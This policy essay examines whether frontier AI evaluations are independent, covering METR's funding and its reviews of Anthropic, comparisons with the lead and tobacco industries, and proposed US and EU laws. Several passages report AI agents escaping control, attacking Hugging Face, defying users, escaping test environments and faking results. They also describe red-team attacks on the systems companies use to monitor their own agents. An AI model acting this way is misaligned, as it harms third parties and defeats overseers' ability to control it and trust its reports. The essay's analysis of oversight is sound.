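Gyges's case against METR rests partly on these social ties and the $10 million from RAND. Coefficient Giving's predecessor had also funded the organisation METR split off from, and had employed several prominent METR staff. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits there is no proof. The essay challenges METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. That seems sensible, since METR would no longer be judging its own conflicts.

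METR's best defence is still its published criticism of Anthropic. Anthropic could have blocked METR's critical October review or removed any part of it, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed no conclusions. Readers can't know whether a less friendly evaluator would have been more critical.

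Other critics dislike METR's connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its donors believe that AI could cause a global catastrophe. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Leicht had warned that policy groups campaigning to make evaluations compulsory look as if they are lobbying for their colleagues' jobs, because the same donors fund both the groups and the evaluators.

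These two complaints seem to conflict, because someone who wants to protect Anthropic's share price would play down the risks, while someone committed to the idea of an AI catastrophe would play them up. Bass reconciles them by arguing that alarm is good for business, because frightening stories make the models look powerful. If he is right, we would expect METR to report that Anthropic's models are extremely capable and that Anthropic is handling them well.

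METR concluded almost the reverse in its October review, attributing the low risk to the models' limits and not to Anthropic's safety work. The November report fits the theory better. Faster progress at Anthropic is alarming but may also appeal to investors, and Anthropic had filed in June to go public. Two reports can't settle the matter, but they do show that METR doesn't simply produce whatever would help Anthropic most.

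Rejecting METR also leaves open who should do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to testing their models. The alternatives raised in September had their own problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review one another's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. Consulting firms and defence contractors have plenty of staff and few ties to effective altruism, but they usually want to sell other services to the same companies. Leicht would prefer commercial evaluators that work for governments and civil society groups. The AI companies would then no longer be the customers, but someone else would have to pay.

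### Has money changed the results?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps who pays for evaluations, while Gyges and Bak-Coleman document personal and financial ties. None of this work compares evaluators' findings by source of funding, so it does not show that money has changed the result of an AI evaluation. The studies of drug trials and pollution audits give good reason to expect such an effect, but they can't show how large it would be in AI evaluations.

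There may also be too few outside evaluations for the usual kind of comparison. Suppose evaluators without financial ties to a company report a serious problem in 50% of their tests, and evaluators with such ties do so in only 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, a study would need in each group about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

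evaluations, or nearly 770 in total. The funding study found only about 166 from outside, on many different subjects. A gap of 10 percentage points would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the results, and a study of those evaluations would probably miss it.

Researchers could learn more from fewer tests if evaluators with different funding examined the same model for the same danger. The studies of credit ratings made this kind of comparison between agencies paid by borrowers and agencies paid by investors. Anthropic could arrange it for AI because it pays Accenture but doesn't pay METR. The two evaluators also differ in skill and experience, so a single disagreement would be weak evidence that funding affects their findings. The evidence would be much stronger if Accenture were consistently more lenient than METR across several models.

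## Where does the comparison with older industries fail?

If METR and Accenture tested the same Anthropic model and disagreed, it might be hard to say which was wrong, because nobody has a unit for how dangerous an AI model is, or a model whose danger is already known to check their tests against. Two laboratories that disagree about the lead in a blood sample can settle the matter because both report micrograms per decilitre and can check their instruments on a reference material, a sample whose lead content is already known.

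AI tests also have trouble showing that a danger is absent. A blood test can show that a child has no more than a certain amount of lead. But a model's failure to carry out a cyberattack shows only that this evaluator, with these prompts and tools, did not get it to do so. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities and should not be the main way of ensuring safety. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that its goal is "not to designate any system as 'safe'".

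Alarming results are ambiguous too. If an evaluator gets a model to scheme against its developer, worried readers take this as proof that the model can scheme, while sceptics reply that the evaluator set it up to do so. Leicht doubts that the two sides could agree on how much scheming should bar a company from releasing a model.

Agreed units did not protect the public in the older cases, though. Cigarette tar was measured in an agreed unit, and the official figures still misled smokers for 40 years. Kehoe also reported lead in standard units. A reference sample containing a known, small amount of lead would have exposed the contamination in his laboratory, but preparing one required a clean laboratory like Patterson's. Good standards for lead depended on independent measurement, so the lack of such standards in AI is a poor reason to leave measurement to the companies. Researchers can already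 make a rough substitute for a reference sample by training a model to have a known fault and checking whether evaluators find it.

### Months instead of decades

AI models change much faster than the older products did. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested 30 models in two years. The FTC, by contrast, used the same cigarette test for four decades. Selikoff could count asbestos deaths because he had a list of men who had entered the trade 20 years earlier, but few AI models will be in use for even two years.

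Remedies that wait for harm to build up will not work for AI. METR warns that events could move too fast for people to respond once the danger is obvious. But much of the delay in the older industries came from companies withholding data and officials waiting to act, not from measuring the harm. Once the EPA decided to act in 1985, it cut the limit on lead in gasoline by about 90% in six months.

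A rule that gives evaluators access to every new model also stays useful after any one model becomes obsolete. Evaluators can grow quickly if they have money. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

### Security and expertise

The West Virginia researchers tested a Volkswagen Jetta by driving it, which put none of the company's secrets at risk. An evaluator with deep access to an AI model, however, might leak the model or give a thief a way in. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, drew on 39 experts and sorted the risks into seven categories, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test. They describe a deadlock in which companies restrict access for security reasons and evaluators can't get the information they need.

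Both companies and evaluators have had security failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers used a stolen METR key for three weeks to run an AI company's models. The key worked only for public models, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached sensitive information. A stolen key to an unreleased model would have been far more serious. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

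As the April breach shows, AI companies already give outsiders sensitive access for ordinary business reasons. Giving a few evaluators access too probably adds little risk, and precautions can reduce it further. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes restricting logins to approved devices and using software that shows researchers transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

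Evaluators can also make a company more secure. In 2026, METR published the results of two three-week exercises. In one, a METR employee attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in the other, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

These exercises also help answer the objection that the real experts work for the AI companies. One or two outsiders found weaknesses that the companies' own staff had apparently missed. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* adds that government institutes have national security information that helps them evaluate models.

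The lead industry also had most of the experts on its product until public money produced independent ones. Money may not be enough in AI, because researchers also need computing power and access to unreleased models to become experts.

### Companies that advertise the danger

Lead and tobacco companies denied that their products were dangerous, whereas some AI companies publicise the danger and ask governments to regulate them. Hiscott (2025), who compares the AI and tobacco industries in *Smokescreen*, accepts that the comparison is weak here and offers a cynical explanation: by stressing how serious and difficult the risks are, AI leaders can present themselves as the only people who can manage them. Regulators who believe this may let the industry design its own oversight, a form of what critics call regulatory capture.

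Alarming results can also be good advertising, because a model that can break into a bank's computers can presumably do a lot of useful programming. Leicht points out that a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. Companies can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results go in the system card.

OpenAI told California investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the state's allegations in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The figures may rest on different definitions, and OpenAI did announce the Hugging Face attack itself. Still, the gap suggests that alarm isn't always good for business, because a company that benefits from evidence that its models are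 powerful is also hurt by evidence that it can't control them. It may well exaggerate what its models can do while understating how often they escape.

Outside control of measurement can correct bias in either direction. In the earlier example of five evaluators, a company that wanted to look alarming could publish only the highest estimate, which would average about 62 instead of the true 50. Publishing all five would correct both this bias and the opposite one.

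Exaggeration also does harm. Leicht argues that people get used to frightening results if nothing follows from them. If a company releases a model despite evaluators' concerns and no disaster happens, opponents of regulation can use the episode to dismiss the next warning. Leicht wants evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation about release, and to distinguish worries about the current model from worries about future ones.

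### Have the 2026 incidents opened the files?

Many older reforms followed deaths or scandals, and lawsuits often supplied the evidence, such as Philip Morris's memos and Monsanto's emails. The attack on Hugging Face is probably the closest AI has come to such a scandal. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

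Politicians reacted within weeks. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called the agents' behaviour a warning shot. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a Senate investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. But the attack killed nobody, and Hugging Face said the intruders had reached only five customer datasets. A scandal with so little visible damage may not sustain the pressure for long. Even deaths don't guarantee reform. The deaths at the New Jersey lead plant in 1924 led only to a conference and a seven-month study.

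The public still doesn't have a full account of what went wrong. OpenAI limited the scope of the outside investigation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said people would be furious if an aircraft maker did this after a crash, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. It has documented 44 cases, at several companies, of agents defying their users, escaping from test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

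California may be able to force OpenAI to reveal more. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the community. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also described its response to the attack as extensive and transparent.

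The state has obtained little so far. Bonta's office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. The complaint says OpenAI has answered the office's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is the state's account, and no court has ruled on it. If the case goes ahead, the state should be able to demand internal documents and question employees under oath. OpenAI could avoid this by settling early, or ask the court to keep the documents confidential.

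Evidence from the case may matter more than the fines. California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants per violation, so the fines for 80 incidents would total only $400,000 if each incident counted as one violation. The state may instead count each misleading statement or each customer as a violation, which could make the total much larger. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates.

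The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Boone reports that at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it hurts children and coaches people to kill themselves. Like the asbestos and tobacco suits, these cases involve people who were allegedly harmed, and they may bring out company files. They could show how OpenAI treated safety warnings in 2026, but lawsuits usually take years, which is much too slow to help anyone decide whether a new model is safe to release.

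### Models that anyone can test

Some AI models are easier to measure than almost anything the older industries made. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and study it. A copy costs almost nothing, and testing doesn't destroy it the way a crash test destroys a car. Researchers can look inside the model, retrain it, and give an identical copy to someone who doubts their results. The developer can't quietly change their copy in the middle of a study, as Meta changed Facebook's feed, or redact their report.

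But models with published weights trail the best closed ones by some months, so testing them can't show what the newest closed models can do. They also usually come without full training records or logs of how the company's own staff use them. If a test finds something dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Published weights probably help most with developing tests, since researchers can check whether a test works before negotiating with a company to use it on a closed model.

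Evaluators who have free access to a model also won't necessarily use it. The latest model evaluation on METR's list that was done without company involvement dates from June 2025.

### Who has to prove what?

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more radically that better evaluations would not help, because evaluation puts the burden of proof on the public. Its author advises ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans.

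The essay starts from a 2023 warning by leading AI experts that the technology could cause human extinction. Because experts disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it, the essay argues that before companies continue their research, they should have to prove it will not kill everyone. Evaluators instead let companies go ahead until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which is much the same standard that Kehoe won for leaded petrol in 1925. Even if somebody does show that a model is dangerous, nobody has to act, and the author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed.

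*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a diverse group of policymakers and researchers who generally want to hold off on far-reaching AI rules until they have compelling evidence. Hiscott responds by quoting S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

Several readers of *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* defended evaluators in the comments. One pointed out that some AI laws exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had often helped get them passed. Others argued that legislators find it easier to require tests that already work. One commenter wrote that in 1962 the FDA gained the power to demand proof that drugs are safe and effective, after a disaster had caused a public outcry and earlier laws had prepared the way. This argument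 is a good answer to the claim that evaluation is useless without regulation, but it assumes that the regulation will come. Another reader worried that people who know little about AI may become complacent when evaluators report that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe.

METR says the world needs early warnings backed by evidence and ways to verify what AI companies are doing to reduce risk. Some of its work puts the burden of proof on the company. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic must argue that the risk is low, and METR judges the argument. In May 2026 it found one such argument inadequate and expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report.

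But Anthropic did not have to withdraw the model or delay the next one, because METR has no power comparable to the FDA's. In an interview quoted in the essay, METR's head said that nothing METR had done up to then amounted to "actually providing meaningful oversight". METR has gained much better access since then, but it still can't stop a release when a company's safety argument fails. Legislators would have to give that power to METR or another body.

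## Which laws and institutions could make AI measurement independent?

An AI company can usually pick its own evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees, and release a model even if the evaluator objects. Governments have started to change parts of this, mostly by asking companies to publish documents or hire auditors, and some members of the US Congress want to go much further. How independent the results would be depends on who chooses the tester, who pays, what access the tester is guaranteed, who may publish, and what happens after a bad result.

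### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies announced a safety accord at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to voluntary standards, including independent audits, and that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. But Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves".

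The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines for the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" for an independent committee of its board to meet and review compliance.

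Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments covers what the auditor may see, whether anyone will publish the findings or what the company must do about bad ones. Anthropic could probably meet its deadline by naming Accenture, which it already pays for evaluation and which is one of its biggest customers. Journalists can check whether companies meet their deadlines, but a company that missed one would not be breaking the law.

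### What Europe can demand

The European Union has a legal power that the accord lacks. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. The Commission can do this if a company's documents don't show whether it is obeying the law, or to investigate a serious risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including the source code.

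The Commission therefore chooses the tester, and the company can't refuse access without breaking the law. After a bad result, the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk, or restrict or recall the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public may still see little of the evidence, because the Act protects trade secrets.

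The Commission is unlikely to test every model, so routine testing depends on the EU's Code of Practice. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test its most advanced models, as well as testing them itself. The company picks these evaluators. The code has two exemptions:

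- The company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a risk assessment or has been on the market for some time.
- It can also go without them if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

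The first exemption avoids pointless work on minor updates, but the company makes the comparison, and an outside test might have shown that the comparison was wrong. The second is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but the company also sets the terms. If it offers only a week's access and demands wide redaction rights, good evaluators may turn it down, and it could then say it found nobody.

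The code also covers models already on sale. Companies must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must not punish evaluators for testing or publishing in good faith. These terms are better than many evaluators have negotiated, but they apply only after release.

The AI Act itself has a larger gap. It does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that this was research, and the Commission could reply that an attack on a real company took place in real-world conditions. It is similarly unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only for its own work.

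### Laws that ask for documents

American states have mostly required companies to describe their testing rather than to allow outside testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports an emerging consensus on rules requiring AI companies to adopt and publish written safety policies, or frameworks.

California's law, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish their frameworks and, with each new model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much third-party evaluators took part. A company could comply by reporting that none did. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by the senator's office in July 2025 while the bill was still before the legislature, presented it as building on a "trust, but verify" approach, but the final law leaves most of the verification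 to the companies.

The law does have useful rules about secrecy. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of material removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk.

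New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Neither law guarantees evaluators any access. They could still help evaluators indirectly, because a company that describes its safeguards publicly gives evaluators a specific claim to test. The company may also face a penalty if the claim is false.

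### Government institutes that need permission

The UK AI Security Institute is in a much stronger financial position. The government started it in 2023 with £100 million, and it has more than 100 technical staff. Taxpayers pay for its work, and civil servants choose the tests, which they can run on Inspect, the institute's own software.

But no law requires a company to give the institute a model. Companies provide early access by agreement, and the public often first learns the results from a summary in the company's system card. A company that disliked what the institute published could refuse to cooperate next time, as it could with METR.

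The institute also depends on ministers, because it is part of a government department and has no separate legal status. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They needed only a press release to change what the institute measures, though there may be good reasons to leave those subjects to others.

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was also called the AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Secretary reorganised and renamed it in June 2025. A year later, a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A draft bill from the same month included a similar plan. Putting the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking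 the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that under the draft bill a politician, the Commerce Secretary, would still appoint the director.

A government can quickly dissolve a body that was not established by statute. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post by the Canary Institute for AI Policy, gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to investigate major computer break-ins. The board had no power to demand evidence, but its 2024 report on an attack on Microsoft's email service found failures and led to changes. In January 2025 the government dissolved the board by memo while it was investigating another attack. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has survived governments of both parties for about sixty years because Congress wrote its duties into law.

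Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The June 2026 draft would have provided $300 million over three years for evaluating advanced models, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*. That would be $100 million a year, a quarter of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in evaluation. The amount matters even more if a company must wait for CAISI's verdict before releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one such plan, warns that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every new model.

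*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the Trump administration already, in practice, approves advanced models before their release. The rules are unclear even to senators. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, August 2026) asks the administration which officials evaluate a model's risk and decide on its release, what legal authority they would use to restrict it, and whether independent experts can take part. Outsiders can therefore hardly tell what evidence would stop a release.

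### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would bring in private companies or nonprofits to do the checking, under a government licence. Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it in July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three levels of duty in that version:

| Type of developer | Threshold | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
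| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish reports on its models, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also passes tests of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year |
| Very large (about five companies) | The same tests at $5 billion and $10 billion | Also retain a licensed independent verification organisation for continuous assessment |

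A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verification organisations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the rules this official would have to write, including rules on what an assessment must cover, how verifiers must disclose their funding, which conflicts of interest are unacceptable and when a verifier loses its licence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

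The July bill would also require a verifier that found an imminent danger of catastrophe to refer it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, then for 90 days at a time, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. But the bill counted an incident as a catastrophe only if it caused at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would not have to act on a referral, and the bill gave the Under Secretary no budget and no power to demand documents.

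Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would learn something from companies' reports on their models, but companies could remove trade secrets and security details (Representative Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Much of the evidence in METR's November report on Anthropic was removed for similar reasons.

Supporters think private verifiers can adapt faster than a government agency. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Representative Trahan's office. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress shouldn't just pay CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet." Somebody does still have to invent many of the tests, and several groups trying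 different methods will probably do better than one. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five leading companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

Competition also has a cost when the company under test is the customer. Suppose a strict report would lose a verifier that client with probability q, and a lenient one would lose it its licence with probability p. If the verifier has N clients who pay the same fee, the strict report costs it q fees on average and the lenient one costs it p × N. Leniency therefore pays whenever

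q > p × N

If q is 50% and p is 10%, a verifier with one client does better by being lenient, and it needs more than five clients before it does better by being honest. But only about five companies would need a licensed verifier, so if five verifiers shared the work evenly, each would have one client.

The government could repeat some of the verifiers' tests to make false reports more likely to be caught. It could also choose the verifier itself, so that an AI company couldn't drop one for reporting bad results. The threat of losing a licence is unlikely to be enough on its own, since pollution auditors in Gujarat falsified readings even though they could lose their certificates.

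Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that it still relies on verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without those standards, a verifier would probably spend much of its time checking whether a company had followed its own policy. The revision is stronger in one respect, because it leaves stricter state laws in place. The July version would have overridden parts of state law, including California's.

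### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. A company with weak evidence would have to wait, so it would have good reason to give testers what they needed quickly, as drug companies do with the FDA. But the bill uses private verification organisations, so who chooses and pays them matters at least as much as in the FRONTIER Act. A lenient verifier could help a dangerous model get government approval.

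The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are released or used internally, so it would cover the models that the European law may miss. The government would write the safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The closest older example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It limits how long they can stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An evaluator at an AI company would face the same temptation, along with the chance of a much better-paid job at the company. Anthropic could not remove a government evaluator the way it can end METR's stay.

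The SAFE draft would also give CAISI powers over AI research itself. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much computing and other input goes into them, and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would be very hard to enforce without good measurements. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis, so a company could meet or exceed the same limit depending on which method CAISI chose.

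The draft would make AI companies liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people. This could help measurement indirectly, because if AI companies had to insure against such claims, insurers would want to know which models were dangerous, as car insurers do with cars. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that governments quickly settle which AI risks insurance policies cover. But there may be too few AI disasters for insurers to learn much from claims.

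Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. If OpenAI kept replacing its models at its mid-2026 rate, it would release around six more generations before the evaluators started work.

None of the three proposals is law. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their supporters will have to start again in the next Congress. Only the SAFE draft has a formal Republican backer.

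### A common fund

Any of these plans could include pooled funding. Every large AI company would pay into a fund, and the fund's board would choose the evaluators, set their fees and decide which company each one tested. In the verifier example, q would fall to zero because a company could no longer drop a tester whose report it disliked.

It need not cost much. The very large developers in the July FRONTIER bill would be companies that spend around $10 billion on AI over three years, or $3.3 billion a year each. A levy of 0.3% on five such companies would raise

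5 × $3.3 billion × 0.003 ≈ $50 million a year

If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including salary, computing and office space, the fund could pay for 100 people, or 20 per company. METR had six evaluators at Anthropic in October 2026.

The payments would have to be compulsory, or a company could threaten to leave after a bad report. The board would need protection too, since it would choose every tester and companies would try hard to get friendly people appointed. One safeguard would be to fill it with outside scientists, as the Health Effects Institute does with the committee that chooses its studies.

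A fund would work best alongside a law that guarantees its evaluators access to companies' models. Without such a law, a company could pay its levy and still refuse to show the evaluators its newest model.

### How much did the auditor take on trust?

The same word, "audit", can describe a week of reading a company's documents or months of inspecting its systems. Accountants separate a full audit, which gives "reasonable assurance", from a quicker review, which gives "limited assurance". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for a similar purpose:

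- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice in AI when the paper came out in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses a particular system. The paper recommends this as a starting point for all advanced AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and less need to take the company's word, and covers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
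- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less on trust. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. The paper considers neither level feasible yet.

METR's work inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI does, though neither organisation has claimed a level. Labelling each audit with its level would help readers of the White House accord's audits, which may differ widely from one company to the next. The labels would be less useful if companies stopped at the lowest level that let them advertise an audit.

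The paper's other proposals would do more for independence. It calls for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditors. An audit's findings would lapse once the model or the company had changed too much. A nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board would set standards, subject to government approval, and could take away an auditor's accreditation. Its oversight would raise the chance of catching a lenient auditor, which was p in the earlier example. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies had to be audited but would also be bound by these rules.

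### Access, tools, and money and staff

Laws and levies deal mainly with access and money, and much less with the tools evaluators use. An evaluator with a legal right to enter OpenAI may still use a grader that OpenAI trained, and the July FRONTIER bill contained no money for building better tools. The World Health Organization's tobacco laboratories had to write their own smoking test before they could stop relying on the industry's. Of the existing arrangements, the UK institute comes closest to doing the same for AI.

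| Arrangement | Dependency it removes | Closest older precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | None | Gujarat's factories, which had to have an audit but chose and paid the auditor |
| European Commission's own evaluations | Access, at least for models on the market, and payment by the company | The Commission's power since 2020 to test cars already on sale |
| Outside evaluators under the EU code | Part of access, mostly after release | Technical firms that tested European cars and were chosen and paid by the carmaker |
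| California's and New York's laws | None, though they make companies disclose more | Registries that made researchers post the results of drug trials |
| UK and US government institutes | Company money, and some tools in the UK's case | The nuclear regulator's research office, but without a regulator's power to refuse a licence |
| FRONTIER Act | Part of access, for about five companies | Financial auditors under an oversight board, whose clients still choose and pay them |
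| MONITOR Act | Much of access, because a company needs approval to release a model | The FDA's approval of new drugs |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Access and company money | Nuclear inspectors who work at the plant |
| Pooled funding | Company control over the tester's pay | The Health Effects Institute, which carmakers and the government fund together |
| AI Assurance Levels | None, but they show readers how much an auditor took on trust | The accountants' distinction between an audit and a review |
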